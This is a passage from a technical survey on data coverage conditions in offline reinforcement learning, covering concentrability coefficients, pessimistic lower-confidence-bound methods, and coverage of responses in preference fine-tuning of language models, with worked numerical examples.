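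Some further assumption is unavoidable, and Jiang and Xie describe several alternatives to completeness. A learner with a set of candidate models of the environment needs only coverage and for the set to contain the true model. A learner with a second set of functions, one of which equals the density ratio $d^\pi/\mu$, can evaluate $\pi$ when $\mathcal{F}$ contains $Q^\pi$. It reweights the data by each candidate ratio and looks for a function in $\mathcal{F}$ whose average Bellman error is near zero under all of them. The errors need not be squared, even though positive and negative errors can cancel, because one of the reweighted averages is the average under the policy's own occupancy.

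Another method, from a 2021 paper by Xie and Jiang, needs only realizability. It compares two candidate functions at a time and groups state-action pairs to which both assign nearly the same values. The data must then cover the occupancy in a simplified environment that treats each group as a unit. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022), this is an even stronger requirement than all-policy concentrability.

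All-policy concentrability is hard to satisfy. Liu and colleagues point out that in medical records, decisions with a poor prognosis may be rare or absent for many conditions. The coefficient is then enormous or infinite, even if the records contain plenty of examples of good treatment. They also give a simpler example with two actions, where the data policy usually takes the good one. Finding a good policy should be easy, but $C$ is large because some policy always takes the bad action. Fitted Q-iteration needs data on that action to avoid overrating it. An algorithm that treats estimates based on little data conservatively can work under weaker conditions, which require the data to cover only a good policy.

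## Partial coverage: data that cover one good policy

Data full of good decisions can still fail global coverage, because some bad policy does things that don't appear in the data. Partial coverage conditions require the data to cover only some policies. The most common one, single-policy coverage, requires the data to cover just one.

### The coefficient of a single policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the coefficient of a policy $\pi$ as the smallest number $C^\pi$ for which

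$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Single-policy coverage bounds this number for one policy, usually an optimal policy $\pi^*$, while global coverage bounds it for all policies. The coefficient for $\pi^*$ is written $C^*$. In a problem with one state, an optimal policy always takes the best action $a^*$, so $C^* = 1/\mu(a^*)$. If there are two actions and the better one makes up 99% of the data, $C^*$ is about 1.01, while the global coefficient is 100.

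$C^*$ equals 1, its minimum, when the data have exactly the optimal policy's occupancy, as expert demonstrations do. Exploratory data that give every state-action pair a probability of at least $\mu_{\min}$ have a $C^*$ of at most $1/\mu_{\min}$. $C^*$ can therefore measure coverage in expert data, exploratory data and mixtures of the two.

### Why a greedy learner fails

A greedy learner, which picks the action with the highest estimated reward, can choose badly even when the data cover the best policy well. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 and a dataset contains 1,000 trials of arm A, with an average reward of 0.6, and one trial of arm B, with a reward of 1. The greedy learner picks B. If B's true mean is 0.3, the learner loses about 0.3 in expected reward per round, even though all but one of the trials are of the better arm and $C^*$ is about 1.001. This mistake would occur in about 30%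 of datasets with the same number of trials of each arm, because a single trial of B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3.

With many rarely tried arms, the greedy learner is almost certain to pick an inferior one. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and each inferior arm gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 records come from the best arm and the other 100 are single trials of 100 inferior arms. About 25 of those arms will have an average reward of 1 in the data, so the greedy learner will pick one of them. A larger dataset does not fix this if the rare arms become rarer as it grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for every dataset size from 500 upwards, there is a bandit problem with $C^* \le 1.1$ on which the greedy learner loses almost 0.3 on average.

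Their remedy is to rank arms by a lower confidence bound (LCB), the estimate minus a penalty that shrinks as the number of trials grows. With $N(a)$ trials of arm $a$, a total of $|\mathcal{A}|$ arms and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the penalty is

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the two-armed example gives:

| Arm | Trials | Average reward | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
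|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.48 | −0.48 |

The LCB learner picks A. Rewards cannot be negative, so a lower bound of −0.48 means we have learned nothing about B from its one trial. If B had given a reward of 1 every time, it would have needed 11 trials to overtake A.

### The pessimism argument

Choosing by a cautious estimate is called pessimism. A short proof shows why it removes the need to cover every arm. Let $r(a)$ be the true mean reward of arm $a$, $\hat r(a)$ its average in the data, and $L(a) = \hat r(a) - b(a)$ its lower confidence bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every estimate is within $b(a)$ of the truth. Let $\hat a$ be the arm with the largest $L$. Its loss relative to the best arm splits into three parts:

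$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) = \big[r(a^*) - L(a^*)\big] + \big[L(a^*) - L(\hat a)\big] + \big[L(\hat a) - r(\hat a)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat a$ has the largest lower bound. The last bracket is at most zero because $L(\hat a)$ lies below the true mean. This leaves

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \le r(a^*) - L(a^*) \le 2b(a^*).$$

The bound does not depend on coverage of the other arms because the last bracket is never positive. The chosen arm may have few records and a poor estimate, but the penalty ensures that its penalized estimate is no higher than its true reward. For a greedy learner, the same bracket is $\hat r(\hat a) - r(\hat a)$, which can be as large as the error on the worst-covered arm. Fitted Q-iteration has the same weakness, which is why its guarantee needs global coverage.

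The best arm's coverage enters through $b(a^*)$, because about $N/C^*$ of the $N$ records concern that arm. Once $N$ is at least $8C^*\log(1/\delta)$, Rashidinejad and colleagues obtain a loss of at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The other arms affect only the logarithm, which grows because all the confidence bounds have to hold together.

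The proof doesn't require $a^*$ to be optimal. The same bound holds against any arm, with that arm's coefficient in place of $C^*$, so the LCB learner does nearly as well as the best arm that the data cover well. It may still miss a better arm that the data cover poorly. If B's true mean were 0.9, the learner would still pick A and lose 0.3. B's coefficient is about 1,001, so the bound against B is too large to guarantee anything.

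A learner can sometimes improve on the data policy even when $C^*$ is infinite. Suppose the best of three arms never appears in the data, which makes $C^*$ infinite, and the other two, with means 0.6 and 0.2, appear equally often. The data policy earns 0.4 on average, and an LCB learner with enough records earns 0.6. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) claims that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement when $C^*$ is infinite, but this is true only in the worst case, for instance when the data contain only one action.

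### Many states and nearly expert data

In a problem with many steps, a penalty has to account for errors about where actions lead as well as errors about rewards. Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract it at every round of value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state from the values of the states that follow. Their update is

$$Q_t(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - b_t(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}(s'),$$

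where $\hat P$ gives the transition frequencies in the data and $b_t$ is proportional to one over the square root of the number of visits to $(s,a)$. For any comparison policy $\pi$, the loss is then at most a term that vanishes as the rounds continue, plus twice the discounted sum of penalties along runs of $\pi$. Only the penalties that $\pi$ itself would meet appear in the bound.

When $\pi$ is a deterministic optimal policy, it takes one action in each of the $S$ states. The penalty on a pair is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N\mu(s,a)}$, so its average under $\pi^*$ is proportional to

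$$\sum_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\sqrt{N\mu(s,\pi^*(s))}} \le \sqrt{\frac{C^*}{N}}\sum_s\sqrt{d^*(s)} \le \sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{N}},$$

where $d^*(s)$ is the frequency with which $\pi^*$ visits state $s$. The first inequality uses the bound on the density ratio, and the second holds because $S$ frequencies that add up to one have square roots that add up to at most $\sqrt S$. With the dependence on the horizon included, the loss is at most about $\sqrt{SC^*/((1-\gamma)^5N)}$, leaving out logarithms.

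Nearly expert data allow a much better rate. The cleanest result concerns contextual bandits with $S \ge 2$ contexts, where the LCB learner's loss is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

again leaving out logarithms, and no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. With 100 contexts and 100,000 records, the expression is 0.001 at $C^* = 1$, about 0.004 at $C^* = 1.01$ and about 0.033 at $C^* = 2$. Halving the loss takes twice as much data in the first case and about four times as much in the last.

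The term $S/N$ comes from contexts where the optimal action never appears in the data. With purely expert data, a context of probability $p$ is missing from all $N$ records with probability about $e^{-pN}$, so it adds about $pe^{-pN}$ to the expected loss. This is at most $1/(eN)$ for any $p$, so the $S$ contexts together add at most about $S/(eN)$. The other term contains $C^*-1$ because the optimal action must make up at least a fraction $1/C^*$ of the data, so other actions are rare when $C^*$ is near 1. In contexts where the optimal action is far more common than the rest, its penalty is so much smaller that the LCB learner picks it regardless of the estimates. The remaining contexts have total probability of order $C^*-1$.

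Copying the most common action in such data is enough when there is a single context and $C^* < 2$. The best arm then has more than half the expected records, and the chance of copying the wrong arm falls exponentially with $N$, faster than the LCB guarantee. With several contexts, copying can fail however much data there is. Suppose context 1 comes up 90% of the time when the policy is in use, and context 2 comes up 10%. Out of every 1,000 records, 804 show the optimal action in context 1, 90 show it in context 2, and 106 show a wrong action in context 2. $C^*$ is only 1.12, but copying always gives the wrong action in context 2. The LCB learner compares rewards and eventually chooses the right action there.

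For problems with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the fast rate only when $C^*$ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly $1/N$. They conjecture that their algorithm is also optimal for somewhat larger values. Their upper and lower bounds also depend differently on the horizon. At $\gamma = 0.9$, their guarantee requires about 100 times as many records as the lower bound. They expect a sharper penalty to close this gap.

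These methods need little computation, but they require repeated visits to the same state-action pairs. The constant in the proof is also so large that, with 100 states, four actions and ordinary settings, the penalty exceeds any possible total reward until a pair has nearly 30,000 visits. The result is therefore more useful for showing how the loss scales with coverage than as a practical algorithm. When almost every state is new, as with camera images or text, visit counts are useless and the learner has to generalise.

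### Pessimism over functions and models

A learner with a class of candidate Q-functions could apply the same argument to policies instead of arms by subtracting from each policy's estimated value an error bound that contains $C_\pi$. In a bandit, the learner can compute the error bound by counting how often each arm appears in the data. But $C_\pi$, as Jiang and Xie point out, depends on the policy's occupancy, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

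Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to know the coefficient. For each policy, their algorithm keeps every candidate function whose estimated squared Bellman error on the data is small. This set is called a version space. The lowest initial value among the remaining functions is a lower bound on the policy's value, provided that the true $Q^\pi$ is still in the set. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest lower bound. Where the data cover a policy well, the remaining functions must nearly agree on its value, so the bound is tight. Where coverage is poor, they can differ widely and the bound is low. In Jiang and Xie's statement of the result, the loss relative to any comparison policy $\pi$ is at most of the order of

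$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies. A greedy search over the same policies has the largest coefficient of any policy in place of $C_\pi$.

One drawback is computational, since a literal implementation has to examine every policy. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version, which alternates between finding the most pessimistic function for the current policy and raising the probability of actions that this function rates highly. It then returns a random mixture of the policies produced along the way. Jiang and Xie point out that finding the pessimistic function is a minimax problem that is hard to solve with neural networks, that the algorithm must store every earlier function, and that it needs more computation as the number of actions grows. The practical version also needs completeness for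 every policy in the class, whereas the literal implementation needs it only for the comparison policy, as long as $\mathcal{F}$ contains the Q-function of every candidate policy.

Another option is to learn the environment itself. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, start from a set $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate transition models that contains the true one. Their algorithm finds the model that gives the recorded transitions the highest likelihood, keeps all models whose predictions on the data are close to it, and picks the policy with the best worst-case value over those models. The lower-bound argument then applies word for word. The loss relative to a covered policy is at most a constant times

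$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

and this holds for all policies at once, even those that use the whole history of a run.

A learner with candidate models does not need completeness, as under global coverage, but the class must contain a model that is correct about every transition, including details of the environment that do not affect reward. Uehara and Sun acknowledge that the max-min search is not computationally efficient. Their alternative repeatedly samples a model from a Bayesian posterior and improves the policy a little in each sampled model. It needs no explicit pessimism, but its guarantee holds on average over problems drawn from the prior, not in the worst case.

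Value-based methods cannot rely on much weaker assumptions. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, study a learner whose class contains the optimal Q-function $Q^*$ and is complete, but need not contain the Q-functions of other policies. They prove that even with $C^* \le 2$ and a class of four functions, the number of records needed can be as large as $\min\{\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|},\, 1/\Delta^2\}/\varepsilon$, up to constants, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss.

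In this construction, the first action leads through one of many intermediate states to one of two final states. At one final state, the action in the data gives a reward of 1. At the other, only one of two actions missing from the data gives that reward, and the learner cannot tell which. Both final states have an optimal value of 1, so the learner cannot use optimal values to tell them apart. The first action's reward gives a clue, but detecting a difference of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples. The other way is to link records that share an intermediate state, but such records are rare when there are many intermediate states. The learner can therefore have a nearly perfect estimate of $Q^*$ and still not know which policy to use.

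Liu, Snyder and Wei show that either a large value gap or a penalty for departing from a reference policy restores learnability, given suitable conditions for estimating values. The penalty changes which actions single-policy coverage requires. Without it, some optimal policy takes one action in each state, so the data need to contain only that action. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the reference policy reweighted by reward, so it gives some probability to every action the reference policy might take. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) therefore requires the data policy to take all of those actions in the states the optimum visits, although the two policies need not be the same.

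A common way to enforce safety constraints is to adjust the penalty for each one during training. This requires estimating how badly every intermediate policy violates each constraint, but the data may not cover those policies. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, avoid this problem by searching over density ratios and policies together. Their method uses only standard optimisation steps and, ignoring logarithmic factors, needs a number of records proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ for a loss of $\epsilon$. But it assumes that the user knows an upper bound on $C^*$, that one function class contains the optimal policy's density ratio, and that another contains the Q-function of every policy.

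### Maximum, average and function-specific ratios

Single-policy coverage still depends on the worst-covered state-action pair that the policy visits. If 1% of the policy's visits are to pairs missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite, even if the data cover the other 99% perfectly. Several weaker measures are more informative in such cases.

One is the second moment, the average squared density ratio described earlier, which also equals the average density ratio under the policy:

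$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\left(\frac{d^\pi}{\mu}\right)^{\!2}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\!\left[\frac{d^\pi}{\mu}\right] \le \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The difference can be unlimited. Suppose outcomes have numbers $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, the policy produces outcome $k$ with probability $2\cdot 3^{-k}$, and the data contain it with probability $5\cdot 6^{-k}$. The density ratio is $0.4\cdot 2^k$, which has no maximum, but the second moment is only 1.6. It suffices for bounding an average error $g$, because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

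$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[g]\big)^2 = \Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{d^\pi}{\mu}\,g\Big]\Big)^2 \le \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\frac{d^\pi}{\mu}\Big)^{2}\Big]\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2].$$

The second moment is still infinite if the policy ever does something that has probability zero in the data.

Both measures guard against every conceivable error, including errors that no function in the learner's class could make. Xie and colleagues count only the possible ones. Their Bellman-consistent coverage is

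$$C^{\text{sq}}_\pi = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

The error-translation lemma implies that this coefficient never exceeds the maximum density ratio, and it can be far smaller. Suppose all the records come from one hospital and the policy is for another, so that the density ratio for patients at the second hospital is infinite. If recovery depends only on symptoms and treatment, and every candidate function uses only those, then a function that is wrong for a patient at the second hospital is also wrong for patients at the first with the same symptoms and treatment. The coefficient is then finite as long as the first hospital's records cover the relevant symptoms and treatments. If the second hospital's patients respond differently to treatment, the assumption is false, and a small coefficient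 does not limit the error there.

Xie and colleagues' full guarantee also allows part of a policy's occupancy to lie outside the data. The proof splits the occupancy into a covered part and a remainder, and the remainder adds to the bound only to the extent that the functions in the version space disagree there. The split is used only in the proof, so the bound holds for the best split without tuning. If the policy visits uncovered pairs 1% of the time, this part of the loss is at most about 1% of the largest disagreement in Bellman terms, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, and it is zero if the functions agree there.

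For model-based learning, Uehara and Sun similarly refine the ratio by replacing the Bellman error with the squared distance between a candidate model's predictions and the true transition probabilities. If the state consists of separate variables that each depend on only a few others, the data need to cover only each small group of variables. For example, ten yes-or-no symptoms make 1,024 states, but if each symptom tomorrow depends on only two of today's symptoms, its density ratio involves only the four combinations of those two, along with the treatment.

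A still weaker measure is available when the goal is to estimate a policy's total value. The error in that value depends only on the policy's average Bellman error, where positive and negative errors can cancel. Jiang and Xie therefore give an averaged version, with the square outside the expectation in the numerator:

$$C^{\text{avg}}_\pi = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

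If the maximum ran over all functions instead of the possible Bellman errors, $C^{\text{sq}}_\pi$ would become the maximum of the density ratio and $C^{\text{avg}}_\pi$ would become the ratio's second moment. A small $C^{\text{avg}}_\pi$ makes the total value accurate, but individual Q-values can still be wrong.

### Coverage of features

These ratios have simple formulas when the candidate functions are linear, $f(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ describes a state-action pair with $d$ numbers. If the class is complete, every Bellman error is linear in the features as well. Write $\Sigma_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi\phi^\top]$ and $\Sigma_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\phi\phi^\top]$ for the feature covariance matrices (without subtracting the mean) under the policy and the data. An error $u^\top\phi$ has a mean square of $u^\top\Sigma_\pi u$ under the policy and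 $u^\top\Sigma_\mu u$ under the data, which gives the covariance version:

$$C^{\text{sq}}_\pi \le \max_{u}\frac{u^\top\Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top\Sigma_\mu u}.$$

For the averaged coefficient, the numerator is $(u^\top\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi])^2$. Maximising over $u$ gives the mean-feature version:

$$C^{\text{avg}}_\pi \le \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\,\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi].$$

The covariance version requires the data to vary in every feature direction that the policy uses, while the mean-feature version only requires the data to cover the direction of the policy's average feature vector. Neither formula contains the probability of an individual action, so both can be finite when the density ratio is infinite.

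Consider a one-step problem in which a doctor chooses a dose and the expected benefit is a straight-line function of it. The features are $\phi = (1, \text{dose} - 2)$. Half the records have a dose of 1 and half a dose of 3, so $\Sigma_\mu$ is the identity matrix. The policies below all use doses that never occur in the data:

| Policy | Maximum density ratio | Covariance version | Mean-feature version |
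|---|---|---|---|
| Always dose 2 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Dose 0 or 4, equally often | infinite | 4 | 1 |
| Always dose 5 | infinite | 10 | 10 |

Two points determine a line, so the records support a prediction for dose 2 even though they contain no example of it. Predictions at doses 0 and 4 are less reliable, because an error in the slope shifts them twice as much as it shifts predictions at the recorded doses. But the error raises one prediction as much as it lowers the other, so it cancels in the policy's average value. The slope error in a prediction at dose 5 has no opposite error to offset it.

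The mean-feature version can be finite even when the covariance version is not. If every record had a dose of 2, the data would not determine the slope, and the covariance version would be infinite for a policy that gives doses 1 and 3 equally often. The average benefit of that policy would still equal the benefit at dose 2. (Here the formula inverts $\Sigma_\mu$ only in the directions that the data cover.) This all assumes that benefit is linear in dose. If the benefit levels off at high doses, the predictions can be badly wrong while both coefficients stay the same.

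The penalty in the linear case is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\phi(s,a)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(s,a)}{n}}$$

for each state-action pair, with a small correction that keeps the matrix invertible. If every pair has its own feature, this becomes $1/\sqrt{n\mu(s,a)}$, the count-based penalty from before. Penalising each pair separately requires only ordinary regression, which makes it easier than searching a version space. However, Jiang and Xie note that its guarantee needs the data to cover all the feature directions the policy visits, and not just their mean. The analysis also assumes that $\mathcal{T}f$ is linear in the features for every function $f$, linear or not, which forces the environment's transition probabilities to be linear in the features too.

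Covariance-type guarantees usually assume that the learner is given the features. Uehara and Sun prove one for a learner that has only a set of candidate features containing the true ones. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the true features, and the ratio of the good policy's action probabilities to those of the policy that collected the data to stay bounded. The search is again inefficient.

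### The definitions compared

The table lists the conditions from strongest to weakest, except that the second moment and Bellman-consistent coverage have no fixed order, because either can be smaller. The linear formulas are upper bounds on the coefficients in their rows.

| Condition | Quantity that must be finite | What the data must cover | Algorithms it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | $\max_\pi\max_{s,a} d^\pi/\mu$ | Everything any policy might do | Greedy methods such as fitted Q-iteration, with completeness |
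| Single-policy coverage | $\max_{s,a} d^{\pi^*}/\mu$ | Every state-action pair the optimal policy visits | Count-based LCB methods; pessimism over models or value functions |
| Second moment | $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(d^{\pi^*}/\mu)^2]$ | The same pairs, with occasional very high ratios allowed | Pessimism over models or value functions |
| Bellman-consistent coverage; for linear functions, the covariance version | $C^{\text{sq}}_{\pi^*}$ | Every error the function class can make, or every feature direction the policy uses | Version-space pessimism; separate penalties for each pair in linear environments |
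| Averaged Bellman-error coverage; for linear functions, the mean-feature version | $C^{\text{avg}}_{\pi^*}$ | The average error, or the policy's mean feature vector | Version-space pessimism and its practical version |

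## Coverage of responses and preference pairs

When the policy is a language model, coverage concerns whole responses. The coverage coefficient compares how often the tuned model gives each response with how often the source of the training data gives it. In the contextual-bandit view of fine-tuning, the policy's occupancy is $\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$ and the data distribution is $\rho(x)\,\mu(y\mid x)$. Dividing the first by the second cancels the prompt probabilities $\rho(x)$ and leaves the density ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$.

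### Prompts and sources of responses

The prompt probabilities cancel only if the mix of prompts is the same in training and in use. Song and colleagues take the maximum ratio only over prompts with $\rho(x) > 0$, so a small coefficient gives no guarantee for kinds of prompts absent from the data. If the mix changes from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, the ratio is multiplied by $\rho'(x)/\rho(x)$. For example, if programming prompts make up 1% of the preference data but half of what users ask, this factor is 50 for programming prompts.

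Theorists often assume that $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, point out that if another language model wrote the responses, that model's coverage has to replace the reference policy's in their bound. The distinction matters because the KL penalty keeps the tuned model near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whereas the reward estimates are accurate under $\mu$:

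$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

The penalty acts only on the first factor. Suppose the reference policy gives a response 1% of the time and the model that wrote the dataset gives it 0.01% of the time. A tuned model that always gives this response is 100 times as likely to give it as the reference policy, but 10,000 times as likely as the model that wrote the dataset.

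A dataset is also only a finite sample from $\mu$. A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) a positive probability, so the ratio is rarely infinite. But a response with probability $10^{-9}$ will almost certainly be missing from a dataset with two responses per prompt. The size of the coefficient relative to the number of records therefore matters more than whether the coefficient is finite.

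### Why a token-level view does not help

In the earlier example with one state and two actions, a million action sequences all passed through the same state, so covering state-action pairs was far easier than covering trajectories. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) both treat text generation as a decision process in which each token is an action and the state is the prompt and all tokens so far. Different token sequences then lead to different states, so covering state-action pairs is not similarly easier for text.

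Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given state. The probability of reaching a state and taking an action there is the product of all the token probabilities up to that point, and the density ratio is a product too:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})}{\mu(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

The ratio for a prefix that ends at the last token is the ratio for the whole response. The ratio for a shorter prefix is a weighted average of the ratios of its possible completions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The largest ratio over prefixes therefore equals the largest ratio over complete responses.

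Small differences at each token compound over a response. If the tuned model is 1.1 times as likely as the data source to choose each token of a 200-token response, the ratio for the response is $1.1^{200}$, or about $2\times10^8$. If it is 1.01 times as likely, the ratio is about 7 for 200 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. Treating prefixes with the same meaning as one state would help, but only if future rewards are the same after each of them. This assumption concerns the learner's functions, as does feature coverage in the previous section.

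### Three conditions and their sizes

Song and colleagues set $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and state global coverage as the requirement that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y:\,\rho(x)>0}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

Local KL-ball coverage requires the same kind of bound, with a constant $C_\varepsilon$, but only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference policy, averaged over prompts, is at most $\varepsilon$. An algorithm that keeps its reverse KL below $\varepsilon$ can only produce policies inside this ball, so the data need not cover any others. Song and colleagues describe the condition as relatively new and trace it to an earlier analysis of RLHF.

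Single-policy coverage bounds the ratio only for the optimal policy $\pi^*$. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) instead applies the bound to a chosen comparison policy, which need not be one the learner can represent.

The sizes below are for responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, with rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. KL divergences use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

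| Condition | Policies the data must cover | Size of the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | All policies | At least about $10^{470}$; infinite if the reference policy never gives some response |
| Local KL-ball coverage, $\varepsilon = 20$ | All policies within 20 nats of the reference policy | Always finite, but at least about $10^{468}$ |
| Single-policy coverage | The optimal policy | At most $e^{20}$, about $5\times10^8$ |

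The global constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ is one over the probability of the reference policy's least likely response, because some policy gives that response every time. There are $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, possible responses, and the least likely one can have at most an equal share of the probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least about $10^{470}$. Only a model that writes tokens uniformly at random would reach this minimum. A competent model gives nonsense a far lower probability, which makes the constant larger.

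Restricting the set of policies can make the constant much smaller. Kim and colleagues study policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$, where the feature vector $\phi$ has length at most 1 and the parameter vector $\theta$ has length at most $R$. The exponential lies between $e^{-R}$ and $e^{R}$, so no policy in this class has a ratio above $e^{2R}$, however many responses there are. A neural network with unrestricted weights has no such limit.

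The bound for the optimal policy has the same origin. Its ratio to the reference policy is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

With rewards in $[-1,1]$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the numerator is at most $e^{10}$ and $Z(x)$ is at least $e^{-10}$, so the ratio is at most $e^{20}$. The bound depends heavily on $\beta$, which Kim and colleagues report is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.01$, the bound is $e^{200}$, about $7\times10^{86}$. These rewards are not extreme, since under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 2 means that people prefer the best response to the worst about 88% of the time.

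The true ratio is often much smaller than the bound. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the reference policy's responses have reward 1 and the rest have reward −1. The ratio for a good response is then

$$\frac{1}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-20}}.$$

If 1% of responses are good, this is about 100. It approaches $e^{20}$ only when good responses are rarer than about one in $10^9$. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* uses a comparison policy that is the base model conditioned on giving an optimal response. The ratio for this policy is exactly one over the probability that the base model gives an optimal response. If the base model does so once in 50 attempts, the ratio is 50, however long the response is.

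### A small KL divergence with a huge density ratio

In the table, local KL-ball coverage reduces the constant surprisingly little, from about $10^{470}$ to $10^{468}$, even though a limit of 20 nats rules out most policies. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a policy can stay within the limit and still have an enormous ratio on a response that it gives only occasionally.

Take a response with reference probability $p$. Raise its probability to $q$ and reduce all the others in proportion. The reverse KL is

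$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

For $p = e^{-100}$ and $q = 0.01$, the first term is about 0.95 and the second about −0.01, so the divergence is about 0.94 nats. The density ratio is $0.01\,e^{100}$, or nearly $3\times10^{41}$. A policy can therefore diverge from the reference policy by less than one nat and still give, once in every hundred attempts, a response that the reference policy would essentially never give.

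In general, a reverse KL of $\varepsilon$ on a prompt implies only that

$$\frac{q}{p} \le e^{\,1+\varepsilon/q}$$

for a response to which the policy gives probability $q$. This is useful for common responses but very weak for rare ones, because $q$ is in the denominator of the exponent. Song and colleagues make the same point when they note that the ratio can be as large as $e^{\varepsilon/q}$. They therefore add the assumption that $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small, and do not derive it from the KL limit.

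A natural radius for the ball is 20 nats. The log-ratio of $\pi^*$ never exceeds 20 in this setting, so its KL divergence doesn't either, and the ball must contain $\pi^*$. But the ball also contains a policy that gives the response with reference probability $e^{-100}$ about 20% of the time. The limit also applies only to the average divergence over prompts, so a prompt that comes up once in 1,000 times can have a divergence of $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$ if the others have none.

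A single response with zero probability under the reference policy makes global coverage fail. It doesn't affect local coverage, because any policy that gives it positive probability has infinite reverse KL and so lies outside the ball.

These worst cases matter for training only if something pushes the policy towards them. The KL penalty is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 10 for a policy that switches entirely to the response with reference probability $e^{-100}$. The switch would improve the penalized objective only if the reward model overrated the response by roughly that much. A reward model whose scores always lie between −1 and 1 cannot do this, and its exact optimum has a ratio of at most $e^{20}$, by the same calculation as for $\pi^*$, even if the scores are wrong. An unbounded reward model could make such an error, and it would not be detectable from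 the data, because an error of 10 on this one response adds only about $4\times10^{-42}$ to the mean squared error under the reference policy. The chi-squared penalty, which a later section explains, penalizes the ratio itself as well as its logarithm.

### What comparisons reveal

The discussion so far allows for data with a numerical reward for each response. Comparisons between responses determine rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt. This constant doesn't affect which policy is best, because a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, but the measure of error has to ignore it.

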